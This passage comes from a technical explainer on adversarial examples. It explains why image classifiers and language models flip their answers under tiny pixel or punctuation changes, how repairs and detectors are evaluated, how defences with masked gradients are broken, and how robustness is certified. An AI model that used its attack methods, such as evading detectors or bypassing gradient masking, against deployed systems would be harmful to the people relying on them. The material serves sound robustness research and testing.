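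A typical member of class +1, with measurements (1, 0.1), scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Lowering the score to zero requires reducing the first measurement by 2 or the second by only 0.2. The classifier has learned the data correctly, but it is fragile because one of the reliable measurements is small. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classes with bell-shaped distributions.

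Their main experiment asked whether fragile features are enough to learn a task. It had three steps:

1. They took the training images of CIFAR-10 and chose a target class for each one. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave the target as its answer.
2. They relabelled the image with the target. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat".
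3. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original test set, with unaltered pictures and correct labels.

One version of the experiment used random targets, and another gave all images of a class the same wrong target. The experiment was also repeated on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
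| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed mapping | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fixed mapping is the harder test because the visible content consistently points to the wrong label. A network that learned "things that look like dogs are cats" would get the test images of dogs wrong, so the score of 43.7 per cent must come mostly from the faint changes, which carried information about real cats.

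In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a more robust network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted small changes fairly well. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the trained network had good accuracy but almost no resistance. The weakness therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

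The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. Of five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the conclusion but accepts that the account explains well why adversarial examples exist and transfer.

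Two results limit the claim. Gabriel Goh found that slight traces of robust features leak into the images with random targets and account for a small part of the accuracy on that set. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and that a new network cannot learn from. Fragile features are therefore one source of flips, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be others.

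The definition covers any set of allowed changes, including changes to a few pixels, but the relabelling experiment used small changes spread over the image. To extend the evidence to few-pixel flips, someone would have to repeat the experiment with images altered in five pixels and find that a new network learns from them.

### When most images lie near a border

The geometric account concerns the space of all possible images, regardless of how a model learned. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in n dimensions, with the equator separating two classes. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. Height above or below the equator is one of these coordinates, so it is usually tiny when n is large. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, at least 98 per cent of the points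 lie within 0.135 of the equator. A small move can therefore flip the decision of even a perfect classifier at nearly every point.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for images whose n values lie between 0 and 1. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. The other classes then cover at least half of the space.
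2. In many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that covers half of the space. Only a tiny volume is more than a distance e away.
3. An image of the class is safe only if it lies in that tiny volume.
4. The chance that a random image of the class lies there is at most the volume multiplied by U, the highest density that the class reaches anywhere.

For L2 distance, the chance that a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within e of a flip is at least

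1 − U × exp(−2πe²) / (2πe).

The smallest possible U is 1, which means the images of the class are spread evenly over the whole space. With U = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives 99.97 per cent. For an image with 3,072 values, an L2 distance of 1 is a shift of less than five grey levels in each value.

The version for few pixels limits the number of changed values, k, and gives a chance of at least

1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n).

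With n = 3,072 and U = 1, this is negative until k reaches 47, so the theorem guarantees nothing for smaller changes. A guarantee of 99 per cent requires 128 changed values, about 4 per cent of the image. One colour pixel has three values and five pixels have 15, so the theorem does not explain the flips found with one or five pixels. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives a separate analysis of few-pixel changes, which requires fewer changed pixels than the theorem does.

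### The density condition and human viewers

The guarantees depend on U, and photographs are far from evenly spread. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, and most combinations of pixel values look like static. If each of the 3,072 values in a class's images were random within half of its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the few-pixel formula would guarantee nothing for changes to fewer than 2,559 values. In the L2 version, the distance would have to be about 18 instead of 1.

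Shafahi and colleagues accept that concentrated classes can escape the guarantee. To test the effect of image size, they enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They prove that enlargement doesn't change the best achievable robustness if the allowed change grows in proportion. They then compared classifiers for the enlarged digits, which have 3,136 values each, with classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photograph classifiers were far easier to flip. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the variety of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

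Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, weaken the condition by requiring the density to stay low only inside one ball that contains part of a class. However, every point on the ball's surface must be close to an input that gets a different answer. In 3,072 dimensions, the outermost 1 per cent of a ball's radius holds nearly all of its volume, so most of the class's images inside the ball lie near its surface. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* points out that arguments of this kind fail if real images sit deep inside their class regions.

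Human vision is a reason to doubt that photographs meet the condition. The theorem applies to every way of dividing the images into classes, including the way people do it. If photographs met the condition for changes too small to see, most of them would have an almost identical copy that people put in a different class. But people do not normally see a dog turn into a cat when every pixel shifts by a few grey levels. Either photographs are too concentrated for the guarantee to apply, or it applies only to changes large enough for people to notice.

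The objection does not show that people are immune. In the digit experiment described earlier, edits of about 26 pixels changed what people saw in 55 of 100 images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study of images made by two methods, in which people agreed with the machine's labels well above chance, so people may notice some of the patterns that networks use. But the geometric theorem alone cannot explain why networks change their decisions after edits too small to change people's.

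### Features that share neurons

Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron contributes to several features. Suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, along directions 120 degrees apart. Measuring A then also subtracts half of B and half of C. A change that raises B and C by 0.4 each lowers the reading of A by 0.4, even though the input contains the same evidence for A.

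If A led by a margin of 0.3, the answer would flip. In a large network, many such overlaps could add up, as faint pixel changes do in the linear account. If so, networks with more overlap should flip under smaller changes. Testing this would require comparing networks that do the same task with similar accuracy but differ in overlap. The arithmetic shows that shared neurons can cause a flip, but not how often they do in trained models.

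### Text has no smallest step

Text can't be changed as slightly as a pixel's shade of grey. An added punctuation mark is a new token, which shifts the positions of later tokens and may change how a word is split into tokens.

Texts are separate points, so faint changes cannot add up directly at the input as they do across the pixels of an image. A comma resembles a strong change to one pixel, except that it also alters how the model processes the tokens after it. The geometric theorem does not apply to text either, because it requires a bounded density over a continuous space. Two studies from 2026 look instead at what happens inside the model.

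Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer passes to the next one. For a small difference Δh between two hidden states, the change in the log probability of the next token is roughly the gradient multiplied by Δh. Its size is therefore at most

length of the gradient × length of Δh.

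Liu and Chu tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, each with at most 4 billion parameters, on 500 items from each of five datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The limit still rose, even though the gradient shrank. In an image network, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, which makes different answers possible.

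The two sets of distances are not fully comparable. The image network's states were all scaled to length 1, so any two could be at most 2 apart. The language model's states were evidently not scaled this way, so part of the growth to 70 may reflect larger numbers in later layers.

A high limit also allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the states differ by (0.8, −0.6), the limit is 5 × 1 = 5, but the predicted change is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. Two other results support a link between the limit and sensitivity. Within each model series, a higher limit was associated with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, and forcing the hidden states to match at one layer made the outputs less sensitive.

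Liu and Chu also compared seven kinds of modification:

- a synonym in the first half of the prompt template
- a synonym in the second half
- a slight misalignment of the tokens
- a larger misalignment, made by reordering them
- typing errors
- changes to spacing, capital letters or punctuation
- paraphrases that replace one to three words

On Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Misaligned tokens also moved them further than synonyms did. This fits the idea that broken tokens matter more than changed wording, since a typing error splits a familiar word while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. But the comparison measured how far the hidden states moved, not whether decisions flipped, and it grouped punctuation with spacing and capitals.

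### Interactions between words

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how combinations of words contribute to an answer. They hid different sets of words and recorded the score of the right answer each time. For two words, the interaction is the score with both visible, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. If "green" alone gives 0.1, "hand" alone 0.2, both 1.5 and neither 0, the interaction is 1.2, which is the extra effect of the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. The formula for larger sets alternates plus and minus signs in the same way.

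They applied this to 50 open models with five prompt templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made a model's answer wrong on a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the combination that had supported the right answer now counted slightly against it.

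When the template changed a model's answer, about half of the important interactions reversed their sign, and fewer than 7 per cent stayed about the same. Most were also unstable when the answer did not change, which means that the shifts cancelled out. A model may therefore change a lot internally without changing its answer.

Qin and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in models with instruction tuning, more parameters or a dense design, and when the prompt included solved examples. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive even when they used a similar number of parameters per token. The proposed reason is that changing the template can send the same question to different experts. All four factors mainly stabilised interactions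 among a few words, and interactions among many words remained unstable.

The interactions add up to the model's score because the formula guarantees this for any function. They describe how a change is distributed over the words, but not which part of the network caused it. They also depend on how the model behaves when words are hidden, and people do not write prompts with words hidden. The suggestion about experts needs a direct test, such as holding the choice of experts fixed while changing the template.

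### Which flips each account can explain

| Account | Faint change to every pixel | Strong change to a few pixels | Added punctuation mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accumulation | Yes, and it predicts that one gradient step often works | Only with a small margin or very uneven weights | Not directly, since there are no faint steps to add up |
| Fragile features | Yes, with evidence from retraining | Possible, but the main experiment used spread-out changes | Possible, but not tested by the image experiments |
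| High-dimensional geometry | Only if the images are spread out enough | No guarantee below 47 of 3,072 values, even in the best case | No, since texts are separate points |
| Shared neurons | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Hidden states and interactions | Not studied | Not studied | Partly: they trace the change inside the model |

The first two accounts complement each other, since fragile features explain where the harmful weights come from and the linear sum explains how their effects combine. One-pixel flips are harder to explain. A search can pick the most influential pixel out of hundreds and try its most harmful colour, but none of these accounts predicts how often that will flip the decision.

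For punctuation, the attention shifts suggested by the separator study, the spreading hidden states and the unstable interactions may be three descriptions of the same process. Testers cannot yet use any of them to predict which comma will flip which answer, so they still have to test the changes directly.

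## Making a system less sensitive, and testing whether the repair holds

A developer can make a system less sensitive without knowing exactly why its decisions flip. Changing the input or adjusting the scores takes the least work, and retraining the model takes the most.

### Cleaning the input

A cleaning step rewrites each input in a standard form before it reaches the model. For text, it can replace unusual spaces with ordinary ones, delete invisible characters, convert lookalike letters to a single standard letter and correct spelling. Two texts that are identical after cleaning get the same answer, apart from sampling noise. Cleaning therefore prevents all flips that depend on the differences it removes, but no others.

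Unicode defines standard conversions for this purpose, but they miss some variants and can change the meaning of a text. One of them, NFKC, turns the wide comma used in Chinese into an ordinary comma. It leaves the Cyrillic "а" distinct from the Latin "a" and keeps the zero-width space, so those need separate rules. It also turns "10⁵ cells" into "105 cells".

Removing punctuation can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Without its comma, "No, refunds are available" becomes "No refunds are available". Correcting spelling can also change the meaning. The misspelling "hypetension" is one edit away from both "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure), so a program that picks the nearest word could choose either.

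Ignoring punctuation also lowers accuracy, by two percentage points for the parser described earlier. A safer cleaner fixes spacing and invisible characters and leaves visible punctuation alone, unless the task clearly doesn't depend on it.

### Correcting the scores

A prompt's format can push a model towards one answer regardless of the question. Batch Calibration estimates this bias from a batch of inputs and subtracts it. Suppose the average log probability over a batch is −0.4 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no". An input with −0.6 for "yes" and −1.0 for "no" would normally get "yes". Subtracting the averages gives scores of −0.2 for "yes" and +0.2 for "no", so the answer becomes "no".

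Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared several repairs, including Batch Calibration, on eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied the capitalization, separators, spacing and option labels. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples. Batch Calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across ten formats on six of them, with almost no extra computation.

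The method assumes that the right answers are fairly evenly distributed. If the right answer is "yes" for 90 per cent of the items, it treats part of that majority as bias. When Seleznyov and colleagues made the most common answer account for 90 per cent of each task, Batch Calibration fell from second to third place among five methods, behind the ordinary prompt. It also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

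Another easy option is to compare the probabilities of the possible answers instead of having the model write one. In the same study, this made all eight models steadier. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation across formats fell from about 16 points to 1.5. However, the study counted a written answer only if it exactly matched the expected text after some tidying, so part of the difference may come from misread replies. Hua and colleagues found that probability scoring was the less stable method for Gemma-2-9B. A developer should therefore test both methods on the actual task.

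### Voting over several prompts

A system can also put the same question in several formats and return the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the system errs 20 per cent of the time under each of five prompts. The vote is wrong if at least three prompts produce the wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

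or about 6 per cent.

Now suppose that all five prompts fail on the same 20 per cent of questions. The vote is then also wrong 20 per cent of the time, so the four extra runs gain nothing. Real systems probably fall in between. If every prompt fails on the same 10 per cent of questions and the remaining errors are independent, the vote is wrong about 11 per cent of the time. Voting also makes errors more likely on some questions. If each prompt independently gets a question wrong 60 per cent of the time, the vote gets it wrong 68 per cent of the time.

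Averaging the probabilities is more vulnerable to one bad format than voting is. If four prompts give the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the fifth gives it 0.02, the average is 0.484 and the system answers wrongly, even though a vote would go four to one for the right answer. Seleznyov and colleagues found that averaging reduced the spread on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, which they traced to formats that sometimes did badly.

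Majority voting, tested on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 with ten of the tasks, reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, while accuracy hardly changed. The absolute gain was modest because both models were already much steadier than the small open ones.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) attributes 54 per cent of the variation in results on individual examples to the interaction between the prompt's wording and the example. A prompt that fails on one question may therefore succeed on another, which favours voting across several prompts rather than searching for the best one. But voting across five prompts takes five model runs for every question the system answers.

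### Adversarial training

Retraining moves most of the cost to a single occasion. In adversarial training, each step has two parts. An inner search looks for the allowed change that does the most harm to an example, and an outer update adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered example. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimise the average, over training examples, of

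max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ),

where x is the input, y its right label and δ the change.

The three-feature classifier from the first section can illustrate one training step. The right answer for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is "yes", and the budget lets one feature change by up to 0.3. The inner search finds that lowering the first feature to 0.2 reduces the score the most, from 0.2 to −0.4. Suppose the outer update adds 0.1 times the altered features to the weights, and 0.1 to the bias. The weights become 2.02, −0.97 and 0.52, and the bias becomes −0.5. The altered input now scores −0.283, which is still wrong but closer to "yes". Training repeats this process over many examples.

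If the inner search takes 20 steps, each weight update needs 20 extra forward and backward passes, so training takes about 21 times as much computation. The protection is also mostly limited to the kind of change used in training. In the few-pixel tests described earlier, one CIFAR-10 model had been trained to withstand faint changes to every pixel. It classified fewer than 5 per cent of images correctly once a search could change 20 pixels.

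### Training against few-pixel changes

Early attempts to train against few-pixel changes failed. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) reports that adversarial training alone did not protect models that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. Zhong and Liu later had more success by using their own search method, sPGD, to find altered images during training. Their sAT method trains directly on the altered images, while sTRADES uses a loss that balances accuracy on the original image against keeping the answer the same on the altered one.

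In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tested whether a one-step inner search was enough. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the three-part sAA test, allowing attacks to change up to 20 pixels per image.

| Training method | One-step inner search | 20-step inner search |
|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 61.7% |

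The long search clearly helps, although a stronger pair of tests later reduced the best figure to 56.3 per cent. An image that is still classified correctly after a search was also classified correctly before it, so the earlier sPGD results imply an ordinary accuracy of at least 75 per cent for sAT and 84 per cent for sTRADES. Networks without such training can reach about 95 per cent on these photographs, so the loss in ordinary accuracy is at most about 20 percentage points for sAT and 11 for sTRADES.

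One-step sAT shows how misleading a self-test can be. The next table gives the accuracy of three models trained this way, each with a different budget, on unaltered images and under two 20-pixel tests.

| Pixels changed in training | Unaltered images | One-step sPGD, as used in training | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 | 70.2% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

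All three models did better on images altered by the training search than on untouched ones, presumably because the search's choice of pixels had become a clue to the right label. A stronger search flipped the models' decisions on every image. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

When the one-step search changes every pixel, this problem usually arises because the changes are the wrong strength. Zhong and colleagues tested whether that explanation held for the 20-pixel model by weakening the one-step changes to between 10 and 80 per cent of their original strength. The model still classified at least 69 per cent of images correctly, so strength was not the main cause. The researchers concluded that the one-step search picks the wrong pixels.

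They also argue that training is harder here because slightly adjusting the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful, so the gradient used for the update changes abruptly. Their remedy combines a trade-off loss like the one in sTRADES with soft labels, which replace a target of "100 per cent cat" with a less extreme one. This narrowed the gap between one-step and 20-step training.

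### Training language models on many formats

Results for punctuation and formatting are less encouraging. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models on examples in varied formats, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread in accuracy across formats fell significantly on only one model, rose on one and showed no clear change on six. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to different formats produced a larger spread and lower accuracy than training on varied formats alone.

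Training on more data and more varied prompts did better on small models. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. Their prompts differed in wording and structure as well as punctuation. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Using one prompt template per training batch and changing it between batches raised the score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B.

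On Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, several of the methods significantly lowered the worst score. A gap of 40 to 57 per cent between the best and worst templates remained after every method. Two more elaborate methods, one penalising differences in outputs and the other differences in hidden states, mostly did no better than varied prompts. Each reduced the difference it penalised in at least some of the training conditions, but the improvement did not carry over to new tasks.

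One obstacle is that different templates often push the same weight in opposite directions. When Sadrieh and Štefánik computed a separate gradient for each template, the signs conflicted on 57 to 64 per cent of the weights. Suppose training on four templates separately would change one weight by +0.6, +0.4, +0.2 and −0.8. The average change is only +0.1. Sadrieh tested a method that finds the majority sign and averages only the values that share it, which here gives +0.4. When training could change all the model's weights, his two versions of this method nearly halved the variance on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

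### Detecting altered inputs

A system can also refuse suspicious inputs without changing the model. *USAD*, by Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a detector that compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the features the classifier computes just before its final layer.

The detector measures how widely the features are spread in the reference set and in the incoming batch. It also adds faint random noise to each image 200 times and records how the features vary, because altered images often lie near a decision boundary and react more. It then computes the difference between the two sets, pools and reshuffles them 100 times, and recomputes the difference each time. If the original difference exceeds 95 per cent of the reshuffled ones, it flags the batch. This limits false alarms to about 5 per cent when the incoming images come from the same source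 as the reference set.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 images that Sparse-PGD had altered in 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels, and it flagged every batch at all four levels. They also tested it against attackers who knew about the detector and tried to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's measurement low. With ten images per batch, the detection rate fell from 100 to 81.8 per cent. With larger batches it rose again, to 99.8 per cent with 20 images and 100 per cent with 30.

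However, those informed attackers changed every pixel slightly. The few-pixel tests used the standard search, which makes no attempt to avoid detection, so the perfect scores do not show how USAD would perform against a few-pixel attacker who knew about it. The paper also limits its iterative attacks to only five steps, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000.

A more basic weakness is that an attacker may need to flip only one decision. The few-pixel batches consisted entirely of altered images. In a separate test with faint changes to every pixel, USAD flagged 65 per cent of batches of 50 when a tenth of the images were altered, 15 per cent when a twentieth were, and 5 per cent when only one image was, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. Larger batches help, but keeping the same reliability takes roughly four times as much data when the share of altered images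 halves. USAD flagged only 6.7 per cent of batches of 1,000 that contained ten altered images.

### Why repairs look better than they are

Many reported gains disappear when someone designs an attack for that repair. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with full access to the model, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the developers' own limits on input changes.

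Some defences clean the image with a step that has no useful gradient. Suppose a cleaner rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and the score is twice the rounded value. Moving the pixel from 0.51 to 0.52 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to search in. To get around this, the attacker runs the cleaner when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient, which is then 2. This estimate is imperfect, but over many steps it is good enough to guide the search.

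Other defences change the image or the network at random, so that each gradient differs from the last. The attacker counters this by averaging the gradients over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long chain of computations, which can shrink the gradient. If each of 50 stages halves it, less than a million-billionth remains. The attacker counters this by describing the image with different variables, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the chain.

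These attacks cut the accuracy of the six broken defences to between 0 and 9 per cent, not counting any adversarial training their designers had combined with them. The seventh kept 55 per cent accuracy. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The better one kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to about 3 per cent of its range, and the researchers could not refute the claims made for it.

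Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds flips that a gradient-based search misses.
- A larger budget does not produce more flips.

Each sign means that the search isn't benefiting from an advantage it should have. A model that shows one of the five signs needs a better test, but a model that shows none may still have masked gradients. Researchers later began to treat models without these signs as free of the problem, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case.

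### A checklist for judging a claim

Suppose a supplier says that 99 per cent of its sentiment classifier's answers stay the same when a review gains a punctuation mark. If the supplier added one random mark to each review, the claim says little about the worst case. A 20-token review allows 630 insertions of 30 kinds of mark. If six of them flip the answer, a random one leaves it unchanged 99 per cent of the time, yet an exhaustive search could flip every review. These checks help to separate a strong claim from a weak one:

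1. Look for a stated budget. The claim should specify which marks or pixels may change, how many, and where. It should also say whether the test used random changes or searched for the worst one.

2. Check that the search took the repair into account. An attack on a system with a cleaner has to search for changes that survive cleaning. An attack on a vote over five prompts has to find one change that flips at least three of them. If the system has a detector, the search has to avoid it while flipping the answer, using the same kind of change that the claim covers.

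3. Look for a search that uses no gradients, with its number of steps. For one punctuation mark, the tester can simply try every insertion. For several pixels, random search is a useful second test, since it exposed the masking in the models trained against sPGD.

4. Test kinds of change that the developer did not use. A model trained on extra commas should also face dashes, missing full stops and invisible characters, and an image model trained on faint changes should also face a few strong ones. The claim covers only the kinds that someone tested.

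5. Compare ordinary accuracy before and after the repair, on the same items. The test should include pairs in which the change ought to alter the answer, such as the two sentences about refunds. A classifier that always answers "positive" never flips, and only this last check would reveal that it is useless.

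## Proving that no small change can flip an answer

When a search finds no flip, a better search might still find one. A certificate rules this out by proving that no change within a set limit can flip one system's answer on one input. It covers only that input, so a tester needs a new certificate for each one.

A verification program can prove that no flip exists, find a flip, or fail to reach a conclusion, which is not evidence of a flip. Many programs calculate an interval for each unit in a network, from the lowest value it can take to the highest, one layer at a time. Suppose two units, u and v, both copy the same pixel, which can have any value from 0 to 1, and the margin is 0.5 + u − v. The two units are always equal, so the margin is always 0.5. The interval calculation treats them as independent, combines the lowest u with the highest v, and gets 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. Because this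 result is negative, the program cannot rule out a flip, although none exists.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system answers correctly and for which a program proves that no allowed change flips the answer. The true robust accuracy is at least this high and at most the accuracy measured under an attack.

### Trying every change

The simplest certificate comes from exhaustive testing. If a tester tries all 630 ways of inserting one punctuation mark into a 20-token text and the answer never changes, this proves that none of those insertions can flip the answer for that text. The method requires no access to the model's internals and works for any model that always gives the same answer to the same input. If the system picks tokens at random, 630 unchanged answers show only that flips are uncommon.

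An exhaustive test can reveal flips that a good search misses. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* compares the two on small models that classify sentences from film reviews. The comparison allowed up to three typing errors per sentence, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. The longest sentences had 206 versions with one error, about 21,000 with up to two, and 1.4 million with up to three. The table gives the share of sentences classified correctly.

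| Training method | Unaltered sentences | After a HotFlip search | After testing every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Training for interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The adversarially trained classifier had learned to withstand HotFlip, the gradient-based search described earlier, so its accuracy fell only slightly in a HotFlip test. But the exhaustive test flipped the labels of about two thirds of the sentences that HotFlip had failed to flip. In one of them, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changed the label from negative to positive.

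### Covering small sets of pixels with larger ones

For images, trying every set of pixels soon becomes impractical, since a 28-by-28 image has 16 billion sets of four. A verifier can get by with fewer checks by testing larger sets. If no combination of values for pixels 1, 2 and 3 flips the answer, then no change to pixels 1 and 2 alone can flip it, because those combinations include the ones that leave pixel 3 unchanged.

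A collection of large sets that together contain every small set is called a covering design. The Fano plane is a famous example with seven points and these seven sets:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Seven points form 21 pairs. Each set contains three pairs, and no pair appears in more than one set, so the seven sets cover all 21. If a seven-pixel image passes a check on each set, no change to any two pixels can flip the answer, and the verifier has done seven checks instead of 21.

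But a check on a larger set, such as {1,2,3}, can fail even if changing any two of its pixels does not flip the answer. Changing all three may flip it, or the calculated limits may be too loose. The verifier then has to check the smaller sets inside {1,2,3} separately.

Calzone, a program that Yuval Shapira and two colleagues published in 2023, uses this method. As Shapira and colleagues describe it, Calzone works as follows for a budget of t pixels:

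1. It takes a covering design whose sets contain more than t pixels each but together include every set of t pixels.
2. For each set, it runs GPUPoly, a fast program that calculates limits on the network's scores when those pixels can take any value.
3. If the limits rule out a flip, it moves on to the next set.
4. If they do not, it replaces the set with smaller ones that cover the same groups of t pixels.
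5. If a set of exactly t pixels still fails, it runs a slower, exact solver, which either proves that the set is safe or finds a flip.

Given enough time, this procedure always reaches the right conclusion. But at five pixels, Calzone often failed to finish within its limit of five hours per image. One reason was its inefficient covering designs, which for five pixels contained on average 8.4 times as many sets as the best known theoretical minimum for sets of their size.

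Very efficient designs exist, but only for certain numbers of points, and 784 is not one of them. CoVerD, the 2024 successor to Calzone, takes an efficient design with too many points and deletes the surplus. For a six-pixel image, it could delete point 7 from the Fano plane, which leaves

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6}, {2,4,6}, {2,5}, {3,4}, {3,5,6}.

These sets still contain all 15 pairs of the six remaining points. They now differ in size, but this isn't a problem because smaller sets are easier to prove safe, and the program can split a large set if its check fails.

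In one run on a handwritten digit with a budget of four pixels, CoVerD started from a design with 292,561 points and the same number of sets, each with 12,720 points. It kept 784 points chosen at random, which reduced the sets to about 34 pixels on average. Another design would have needed fewer than half as many sets, with about 41 pixels each. But in a quick trial, GPUPoly proved 94 per cent of the 34-pixel sets safe and only 66 per cent of the 41-pixel sets, so CoVerD predicted that the smaller sets would take less time overall. The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and used about 659,000 runs of GPUPoly, roughly one for every 24,000 possible sets of four pixels.

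On images where no change within the pixel limit could flip the answer, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone when the limit was four pixels and 5.1 times as fast when it was five. It also proved within 42 minutes that changing six pixels could not flip the answer for some images. In harder tests with five or six pixels, it reached a conclusion within five hours for 73 per cent of the images. All these networks were small by current standards, and the results for colour photographs from CIFAR-10 cover changes of at most three pixels.

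### Tighter limits for a few pixels

When GPUPoly checks a set of 34 pixels, it allows all 34 to change at once, even if the certificate only needs to cover changes to up to four. Allowing these larger changes makes the limits looser. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) remove much of this excess in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*.

Programs such as GPUPoly work with convex shapes, which contain every point on a straight line between any two of their points. The images that differ from an original in at most t pixels do not form a convex shape. For example, if t is 1, an image with only pixel A changed and an image with only pixel B changed are both allowed, but the image halfway between them has both pixels partly changed and is not. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the allowed images.

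Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe this hull exactly. They measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the furthest the pixel could move in that direction. An image is in the hull if every pixel is within its legal range and these fractions add up to at most t, the number of pixels allowed to change. If t is 2, the hull includes an image with four pixels changed halfway but not one with four pixels changed fully.

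The lowest value of a linear formula over the hull is the same as its lowest value over the images that are actually allowed. A program can therefore find it by working out how much each pixel can lower the formula and adding up the t largest falls. In one example from the paper, a unit in a small network computes

2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃,

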